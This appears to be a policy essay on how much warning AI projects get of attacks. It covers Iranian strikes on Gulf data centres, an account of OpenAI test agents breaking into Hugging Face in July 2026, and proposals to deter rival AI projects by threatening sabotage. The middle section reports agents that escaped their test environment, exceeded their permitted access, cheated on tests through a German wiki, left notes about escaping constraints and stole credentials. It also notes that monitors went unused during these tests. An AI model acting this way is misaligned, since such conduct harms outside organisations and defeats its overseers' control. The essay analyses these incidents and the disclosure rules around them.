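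The condition for attacking Stargate was arguably met in July, when the United States reportedly bombed a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, in Iran. According to Tom's Hardware, Iran said it had retaliated by hitting Amazon in Bahrain, but it left Stargate alone. ACLED's explanation is that the UAE had restored flights and trade with Iran after the ceasefire. ACLED recorded no Iranian attacks on non-military infrastructure in the UAE between the US–Iran memorandum of 17 June and the end of July, but it recorded ten in Kuwait and seven in Bahrain, both of which had carried out attacks on Iran in early July. The UAE's restored ties with Iran were therefore a better guide to the risk to Stargate that summer than the video was.

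### What a month's notice was worth

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with several availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres, and AWS keeps zones physically apart so that a single accident won't disable two of them.

After a strike damaged the first Bahraini zone in early March, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. Most had done so before disruption to a second zone in April made the whole region unavailable, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), a Reuters report. On 15 September, AWS announced that it had exhausted every option for recovering the data the others had left there, a loss that *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes as permanent. The first strike therefore gave customers in Bahrain about a month's warning in which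 they could save their data.

In the UAE, AWS could not recover data that customers had stored only in one particular zone. Customers who had kept a copy in another region before the war did not need a warning to protect their data.

Copies in a neighbouring zone gave less protection. AWS keeps the zones in a region within 100 km of each other, far enough apart that most fires and floods would hit only one, but well within the range of a single attacker. It said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". As an invented example, suppose each of two zones has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a year. The chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000 if the risks are independent, but 1 in 200 if an attacker who destroys one has a 50% chance of also destroying the other.

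### Redesigning the Emirati campus

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a five-gigawatt AI campus originally planned for a single site of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly changing this plan, in a story The Straits Times carried as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of the story's six anonymous sources said the project would probably become a network of data centres spread across the country instead.

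Officials were also considering putting some buildings underground and placing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Three sources said the new design included equipment to intercept and jam drones and missiles. Another source mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase would go ahead at the existing site with some modifications, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start working in 2026. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or what it would cost.

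*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran wanted to create hesitation about these projects and failed. Soliman wrote it in May, before the news of the redesign. The UAE has not abandoned the campus, which supports his argument. But spreading the campus out and burying parts of it would presumably make it more expensive, and imposing costs was one of the aims RUSI's researchers attributed to Iran.

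The next table gives rough estimates of how long such protections take, with evidence from the Gulf where there is any.

| Protection | Time needed | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending staff home | Hours | The IRGC's deadline allowed about a day |
| Redirecting traffic to computers already running elsewhere | Hours | AWS advised customers to do this within two days of the first strikes |
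| Copying a trained model or essential records | Hours to days | None |
| Moving a customer's whole operation to another region | Days to weeks | Most AWS customers in Bahrain left within about a month |
| Adding backup power, cooling, jammers or interceptors | Months | The UAE was still working these into its design in September |
| Replacing badly damaged data centres | Many months | AWS planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027 |
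| Building underground or spreading a campus across a country | Years | The UAE was still revising its plan six months after the first strikes |

An AI company could therefore save its staff and its trained models with a day's notice, but not its buildings or most of its processors. Air defences take months to arrange and may not be available when the company wants them. ACLED says interceptor stocks fell as the war went on, and that American forces reportedly let through some missiles and drones that did not threaten those forces.

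Rezaei's condition at least gives companies something to watch for. If the United States resumes the war, they should expect attacks on data centres and start on the quick measures immediately, because Iran's drones reached Amazon's data centres in March, the morning after the bombing began.

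## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was one of its customers. Amazon knew that a war had begun the day before Iran's drones first hit its data centres, but Hugging Face had no comparable warning.

While OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, they left the environment they were permitted to use and attacked Hugging Face, apparently because it might hold solutions to the test. OpenAI had not ordered the attack and did not know about it. Hugging Face had no warning, but OpenAI had some, because its staff had seen signs of trouble since May.

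### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a test | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders |
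| 7 July | The tests resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, once it detected them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely attackers | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports | The public |

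Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated system picked the intrusion out of the ordinary noise in its security records. The attack began on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a member of staff within minutes on any day. It reported the break-in to law enforcement but could not identify the AI model behind it. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory.

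On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later a security tool flagged strange activity in OpenAI's network, where the agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, which connected the two investigations.

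In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the activity in its own network, but the alert came six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so it might have identified the attacker anyway.

### What OpenAI had seen

The first sign came more than six weeks before the attack, the second two weeks before and the third six days before. On 27 June the on-call staff traced the alert to the same kind of test that later led to the attack on Hugging Face, and advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI does not say why, but the staff may have taken signs of hacking as evidence that a hacking test was working.

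On 5 July the responders were investigating an internal service that had failed the night before. Unlike the engineers at Natanz, they learned within a day that the failure was not an ordinary fault. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they knew about, but on 8 July agents reached the internet again by another route. The leaders handling the July incident did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, which another team had seen in May. Similarly, FBI agents in 2001 lacked information that the CIA had.

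In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary from the same day, uses the stronger "should". Hindsight is less of a problem here than with 11 September, because staff saw these signals at the time and decided what to do about them. But a fair judgement would also require knowing how many similar alerts led to nothing.

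After earlier incidents, OpenAI had also paused internal use of a model built for long tasks. It did not publish a post on the safety of such models until the week of 20 July, after the attack had ended.

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her counterparts in 14 other states listed "red flags" in a letter to Sam Altman on 3 August. One agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself about escaping OpenAI's constraints. Monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from so many tests.

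All of this came from unnamed sources in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The attorneys general left out the story's caution that Reuters could not establish whether the notes and the disconnected monitors had anything to do with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. Its later technical report gives some support to the claim about notes, since it describes agents leaving messages for one another from May onwards.

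Outsiders have checked only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). All three signs came before 7 July, so the account of what OpenAI knew comes from OpenAI itself and from unnamed sources. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks such groups cannot be fully independent because they need the company's goodwill to keep their access (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

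### Could any of it have reached Hugging Face?

OpenAI's staff are not known to have noticed anything by 5 July that pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI found the evidence that did when it later reconstructed the agents' activity. In May, agents had used Hugging Face accounts that did not belong to them, though OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack. On 8 July, agents were asking one another for material kept on the site. On 10 July, they gained access to accounts there, about 19 hours before they first extracted confidential data. Someone reading the agents' messages at the time could have warned Hugging Face a day or two ahead.

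Delangue told Fortune (2026) that he did not know why the leading laboratories fail to analyse their agents' logs, which to him sounded like "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had automated monitors that read its agents' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It claims that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve them.

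If staff had received such an alert, they could have switched off the tests, which would have been better than warning Hugging Face. Russia had no way to recall Ukraine's drones, but the people at OpenAI who were best placed to see the attack coming also controlled the agents carrying it out.

OpenAI could also have given a vaguer warning earlier. If it had told the industry in June that its agents were getting onto the internet without permission, Hugging Face would have had a form of strategic warning. Hugging Face hosts many of the datasets that AI laboratories use for testing, so it might have guessed that its site would interest an agent stuck on a test. It could then have arranged weekend cover.

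On 6 July OpenAI did tell one outsider, the company that makes the internal service's software, about a flaw in the service. Reporting flaws to vendors is routine in the software industry, but OpenAI later argued that the industry has no standard for reporting what AI agents do.

Another victim might have raised the alarm. On 9 July the agents broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they later used it in the attack on Hugging Face. If the customer had noticed and gone public at once, Hugging Face would have had about two days' warning.

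### The German wiki

People outside OpenAI had already seen its agents misbehave. Nolan reports that for roughly two months, agents used DseWiki, a German website about programming, to exchange tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI.

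The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. These traces were public and plentiful, and many came close to identifying who had left them. But a volunteer clearing unwanted posts from an old website had no particular reason to tell an AI company in another country. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed the pages and published its findings on 4 September.

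OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day but did not say when it had learned of it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

### How delay spreads surprise

Other cases took even longer to become known. An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, but the Australian government did not receive a report of it until 10 September. Intrusions by Google's Gemini in May were confirmed only around 19 September. In October it emerged that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

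| Incident | When it happened | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | OpenAI told the victim on 20 July | 9 days |
| German wiki | Deletions began in June | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | At least 67 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Report to the government on 10 September | 84 days |
| Gemini intrusions | May | Confirmation about 19 September | At least 15 weeks |

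A delay of this kind has two parts, the time a company takes to notice and the time it then takes to tell anyone. In the Hugging Face case, nearly all of the delay came before OpenAI noticed, since it told the victim on the day it made the connection. Anthropic's delay also seems to have come largely before it noticed, because RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the company detected the incidents in late September. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki for weeks. The dates alone do not show which part was longer for Medicare or Gemini.

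The effect on everyone else is the same. By 11 July the Medicare access and the Gemini intrusions had already happened, and agents had been posting on the wiki for weeks. No AI company had disclosed any of this, though the wiki posts had appeared on an open website. If the incidents had been disclosed, any company with a website would have known that AI agents were getting into places where they did not belong. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, but only in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

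Prompt disclosure of every incident would create a different problem, because the useful reports would be hard to find among the rest. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one count of tens of thousands of incidents. As an invented example, suppose companies report 20,000 incidents a year, and 20 of them come shortly before a serious attack on an outsider. Only one report in a thousand would be useful, and people would soon stop reading them. If 200 of the reports involved an agent reaching somebody else's systems, and all 20 useful ones were among them, someone who read only those 200 would find one in ten useful.

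### Two readings of the case

In one respect, the case fits well with the hope that a serious threat would give gradual warning. On 20 April, almost twelve weeks before the attack, OpenAI's agents first left a file where they should not have. They were exchanging messages by mid-May, reached the internet later that month and took control of an internal service in June. Each stage was more serious than the last, and OpenAI's staff noticed several of them.

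Hugging Face saw none of this as a growing threat. About 44 hours passed between the agents' first access to confidential data and the last large theft in OpenAI's timeline. There was also no hostility to escalate, because OpenAI was a customer and the agents were looking for test answers. A security team with a list of enemies would have had no reason to include OpenAI.

The second reading is much stronger for a company in Hugging Face's position. Under the argument for gradual warning, the target can rely on someone else to read the traces and pass them on. In this case, someone else read a few of the traces but did not pass them on, partly because nobody at OpenAI yet knew who the target would be.

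OpenAI was a victim too, which makes the first reading less reassuring for an AI company worried about its own agents, even though the company can watch them from the start. Axios reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. By then OpenAI's staff had seen three warning signs, and Hugging Face had publicly described an attack by AI agents.

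### Duties to disclose

When the wiki story broke, no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Nolan. California has a reporting law, but officials there said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its threshold, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a working group on advanced AI, declared that AI companies must report security incidents immediately and repair the harm, but it specified no penalties.

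The European Union's AI Act goes further. Nolan writes that companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within 15 days in most cases and two days in the worst. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI signed cover security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki full of agents is not clearly either.

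The length of the deadline would have mattered a great deal in July. The table applies both deadlines to the signs OpenAI's staff saw, taking 26 May as the date of the first sign.

| Sign | Report due within two days | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 28 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | 29 June | 12 July, during the attack |
| 5 July | 7 July | 20 July, a week after the attack |

These signs may not have counted as serious incidents, since no outsider was yet known to have suffered harm. A report would also have gone to the AI Office, which would then have had to work out whom to warn. And because the deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, it doesn't push the company to look for one, so it would not have shortened the delay when OpenAI had failed to notice the signs.

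In September, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish its own framework for reporting such incidents. It also now expects staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the test keep running because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had been classed among the most severe, they would have had to establish that it was false to keep the test running.

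## Proposals to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage

OpenAI never intended to attack Hugging Face, so it had nothing to announce beforehand. A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project may prefer to announce its intentions, because the rival might then give up the project to avoid an attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states should deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

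If MAIM worked as intended, an AI project would know in advance which work might provoke a rival, and mild attacks would come before severe ones.

### Why a state might attack a rival's project

The proposal starts from the possibility of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which restates the reasoning and answers its critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the only state with such AI could develop weapons far faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its promises of peaceful use would not reassure those rivals.

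The main worry behind these proposals is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. A country with a lead of a few months could use a recursion to pull far ahead. It could also lose control of the resulting systems, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals.

States that fear this also have ways to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax, and think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

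In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney describe the resulting choice in a scenario where the United States is ahead. In that scenario, China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it, and the United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China. If both governments understand this, they can agree to slow down, and neither has to attack. In Schelling's terms, each would threaten brute force to coerce the other. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the real world would work like this.

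### What the target would see

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI work, gives two reasons for such a ladder. The ladder gives the rival a chance to back down, and it lets an attacker who is unsure whether mild methods will work try them before harsher ones.

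The cases at Natanz, at ByteDance and in the Gulf give some guidance on what the target would notice at each stage, but predicting this is still partly guesswork.

| Attack | What the AI project might see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Usually nothing, or an odd log-in | Months later, or never |
| Covert sabotage | Failed training runs, poor results, equipment that wears out early | As the damage occurs, though it looks like a fault |
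| Open cyberattack | Computers that stop working, perhaps with a claim of responsibility | When the attack begins |
| Strike on a data centre or its power supply | Incoming missiles or drones, or an explosion | Minutes ahead at best |
| Wider hostilities | Troop movements, departing diplomats, attacks on other targets | Possibly days or weeks ahead, with the timing unclear |

The mildest attacks are the hardest to detect. A company might miss the espionage and blame the covert sabotage on faulty equipment, so the first attack it recognised would be an open one. The attacker could then believe it had given two warnings when the company had recognised neither.

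Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if all other communication fails, a state can use early attacks to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. This succeeds only if the rival realises it has been attacked and understands what the attacker objects to. They also argue that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state whoever is responsible. This is reasonable if the aim is to make a project look like a bad investment, but a government that wants to give in has to know whose demands to meet. An attacker could explain itself privately to the rival government, which might not tell the company that runs the data centre.

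An attacker can skip the milder stages of escalation. A state that thought its rival was a few weeks from superintelligence might start with a missile strike. It might also have saved the most useful software flaw it knew of for that moment, as Axelrod and Iliev's model would predict.

### Known threats and hidden weapons

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack, but the Americans learn of it only after a rogue general has ordered one. A threat can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. The political scientists Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that Kubrick's machine would have worked just as well if the Soviets had announced it. Many modern weapons would become less effective if revealed, because an adversary who learned how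 they worked could take countermeasures.

They give the example of the American effort to track Soviet submarines in the 1960s. The United States was very good at finding the submarines that carried ballistic missiles, but its leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the Soviets did make them quieter. The United States took years to recover some of its lost ability to track them.

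Yet states do sometimes reveal such secrets. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that a state in a long peacetime rivalry is more likely to do so when it could duplicate the capability and when it doubts that its adversary can respond with countermeasures. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, which exposed Moscow's account of the incident as false. Both conditions held, because the interception method was useful but hardly unique, and changing the Soviet communications would have been slow and expensive.

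The same two conditions suggest which kinds of AI sabotage a state could openly threaten. It can advertise its missiles, because a company that knows about them still cannot quickly move a data centre out of range. It can also advertise its control over spare parts if the target would need years to find other suppliers. But a flaw in the software that runs a cooling system loses most of its value once the target knows where to look, and an employee who has agreed to corrupt training runs becomes useless.

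So a state can most easily threaten the most violent attacks, but must hide many of the means for limited ones. This is a problem for MAIM, which needs limited attacks for gradual escalation. A project could know for years that a rival could bomb it without knowing that the rival could also switch off its cooling.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a state can reveal what it is able to do while hiding the technical details. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft worked but misled it about how. A state could similarly sabotage one minor training run and send its rival the proof. The rival would take the threat more seriously, but would also start searching its systems. This would be less risky for the attacker if it had several independent ways in. Claiming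 to have a secret weapon without demonstrating it would also be less risky, though the rival might not believe the claim.

Secrecy can also leave the officials who make threats unaware of the plans of those who would carry them out. Green and Long describe American military programmes so restricted that very few people have a full picture of them. A diplomat negotiating over AI might not know what sabotage his own government had prepared or already begun, so he could sincerely give an assurance that was wrong.

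### Which work would provoke an attack?

*Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed. Applied to one state that is trying to stop another's AI project, they are roughly these:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line.
2. The deterring state can tell when the rival has crossed it.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes that the state is able to carry out its threat.
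5. The rival believes that the state is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival hopes to gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

MIRI thinks MAIM's main problem is its lack of clear red lines that a state could monitor. A nuclear missile in flight is unmistakable, but companies automate AI research a little at a time. A state could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Wildeford and Delaney raise the same objection.

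Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the original paper does name a red line, which is AI recursion. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI without human researchers.

MIRI objects that this line comes too late. If the recursion takes only days or weeks, rivals may have no time to identify it and respond, and even a slower one would leave little margin for error. MIRI would prefer states to draw the line much earlier, such as at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, though this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that inspections could eventually support lines drawn at an earlier stage.

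They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without specifying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. The second example is weak evidence, since America's rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Still, the general point seems right, because people often keep well away from a limit when they don't know exactly where it is.

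A vague red line gives the project poor warning, though. A company that does not know which experiment would provoke an attack may avoid several of them, which is what the deterring state wants. But if the company carries on, its security staff cannot tell how many more experiments it can run before an attack.

### Seeing into a rival's project

A state also has to find out whether its rival has crossed the line. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers might hide data centres or spread their training across many sites. Even if the sites are visible, a foreign government may struggle to judge how capable and dangerous the models are. According to MIRI, developers themselves have been unable to predict how good their next model would be at tasks such as finding software flaws, and engineers can improve a model considerably after its main training. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence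 Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on reliable observation, which is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

The deterring state therefore faces its own version of the warning problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance that a rival begins a recursion this year is 5%. The state's spies would detect 70% of real recursions, but they would also report one in 10% of years without one. The chance that a report is correct is

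(0.70 × 0.05) ÷ (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27.

Almost three out of four reports would be false, so if the state attacked whenever it received one, most of the projects it attacked would not have crossed the line. Such a project could follow every rule its rival had announced and still be attacked, with no warning in its own conduct or in the rival's public statements.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks. They argue that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would reduce it through talks, inspections and systems that verify where advanced chips are. This is a fair answer to the objection that MAIM creates the danger, but it is weaker against the objection that deterrence would fail until the inspections existed.

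*Superintelligence Strategy* says that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only with the inspections it is demanding. The state could instead threaten something other than the suspected AI work, but that would be a much more aggressive threat. The problem is less serious if ordinary spying already reveals a good deal, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence services to spy on rival AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

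### Would sabotage stop a determined rival?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), questions whether the threat would deter a state even if everyone believed it. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote the paper, halting a project has essentially the same result for a state as suffering an attack, the "loss of the program". A state might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

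A small calculation shows when this objection works. Suppose, again with invented figures, that success in a fast project is worth 100 to a state, that continuing costs 10, and that a rival will certainly try to sabotage it. If the sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, continuing is worth

100 × (1 − *q*) − 10.

Giving up has a payoff of zero, so the state should continue unless *q* is above 90%. If success were worth 1,000, *q* would have to be above 99%. Since MAIM's advocates describe the prize as world domination, deterrence seems to require sabotage that almost never fails.

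But Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without halting AI development. A state can push its rival towards less dangerous methods by threatening sabotage only if the rival starts a recursion. Suppose a slower project is worth 40, also costs 10, and attracts no sabotage. It is worth 30 overall, so the rival should choose it whenever *q* is above 60%. The RAND objection, though strong against a demand to stop everything, is therefore much weaker against a demand to avoid one method. The rival must also be sure that the slower project is safe from attack, and false alarms would make it doubt this.

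It is uncertain whether sabotage could succeed even 60% of the time. MIRI notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved copy if someone corrupts a run. If malicious software started damaging equipment, staff could also cut the power before the software reached most of the machines. *Refining MAIM* describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. The paper acknowledges that these exercises are a limited sample. Their results also depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

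Destroying the buildings would do more damage, but the target can rebuild. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year and an attacker destroys 90% of it. If new construction continues as planned, the country regains its previous level in about 11 months. It is about ten months behind its original schedule one year after the attack, and only about four months behind after two years. The delay would be much longer if the attacker also stopped the chip factories, which may be why Hendrycks and Khoja stress how fragile the supply chain is. Their standard for success is also modest, since MAIM only has to hold off destabilising projects for some years while states work out a more dependable arrangement.

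### The $20,000 attack

In 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, claimed that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year.

Perrigo covered the claim for TIME magazine in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who wrote the report, spent a year on their research and visited a large American company's data centre with former special forces soldiers. They say they circulated the full text inside the White House, but TIME saw a version that left out the details of the attack.

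Outside readers therefore cannot check the $20,000 figure, because they do not know which component the attacker would damage, how likely the attack is to succeed, or whether the price includes getting into the building. TIME quotes two responses, but neither addresses the cost of this attack. OpenAI said that claims about its own security appeared outdated, but those claims concerned the theft of its models. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, agreed that Chinese attackers have the advantage over American AI companies. Gladstone may also benefit commercially when officials worry about AI security.

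The claimed length of the outage is easier to believe. According to the authors, China makes most or all of the supply of many critical components, and many of them take several years to get. A site that lost one and had no spare could easily be out of action for months. Amazon's sites in Bahrain were still offline more than six months after drones hit them in 2026, though this shows only that long outages happen, not that a cheap attack can cause one. The authors also say they learned of an attack on one component that would have disabled a similar data centre for months if it had worked. They name neither the company nor the component, so outsiders can't confirm this either.

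If the claim is true, there is much less reason to expect large attacks to be easier to notice than small ones. An attacker spending $20,000 needs few purchases and perhaps few helpers, so the preparations might leave hardly any traces. Individuals could also afford such an attack, if they knew which component to target.

The Harris brothers suggest one sign that a company could watch for. They expect that deliveries of Chinese generators and transformers would slow down if China came to believe that the United States was close to superintelligence. This could give useful strategic warning well before any attack. But waits of several years are already common, so a company would struggle to tell a hostile delay from an ordinary one.

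### Would a government take the risk?

A preventive attack is one that a state makes to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt a state to launch one over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human abilities. They consider preventive war unlikely, but think a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

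That reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which the country behind attacks the leader. A project in second place might assume that nobody would bother to sabotage it, and so overlook the danger from the leader.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that leaders would recognise the danger in time, or be confident enough in their judgement to risk a war. They observe that people treat AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change as governments understand a new weapon, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Iran's strikes in the Gulf have since shown that a state will hit data centres. But Iran was already at war, and analysts have not suggested that it was trying to stop a rival from training a more powerful model.

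Fear of retaliation may also deter an attacker. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy as an example of a vague threat that works. If the policy works as well as they think, it could also deter China from sabotaging American data centres. MAIM would then restrain the United States much less than it restrains China.

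Researchers at RAND have also proposed alternatives. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Their approach suits a target that expects little warning, because measures such as stocking spare electrical transformers help regardless of who attacks or when.

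### Hiding the project

A state that rejects MAIM could hide its AI projects instead. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its data centres, threatens massive retaliation, and makes it hard for rivals to know how advanced its work is or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a hidden and heavily protected race would cause panic. Secrecy conceals reassuring facts as well as alarming ones, so a rival that cannot see whether a recursion has begun may assume that it has. They add that if a state hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, its rivals will take this as confirmation of hostile intentions. Building a bunker to withstand an attack could therefore lead rivals to attack sooner.

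Hiding a project helps only if it reduces an attack's chance of success by a larger factor than it raises the chance of attack. Suppose an open project has a 2% chance of being attacked in a given year and an attack would succeed 80% of the time (both figures are invented). Its chance of being destroyed that year is 1.6%. If hiding the project halves the attacker's chance of success but raises the chance of attack to 5%, the chance of destruction rises to 2%. In this example, hiding would help only if it less than doubled the chance of attack.

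MAIM depends on projects being somewhat exposed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI study, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that security would have to be strong enough to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to observe the work and sabotage it. They are uncertain whether such a situation would be stable and consider the risk of war high. The required level of security may not exist, because a weakness that a foreign intelligence service can exploit may also be open to a skilled criminal group or to an AI agent looking for test answers.

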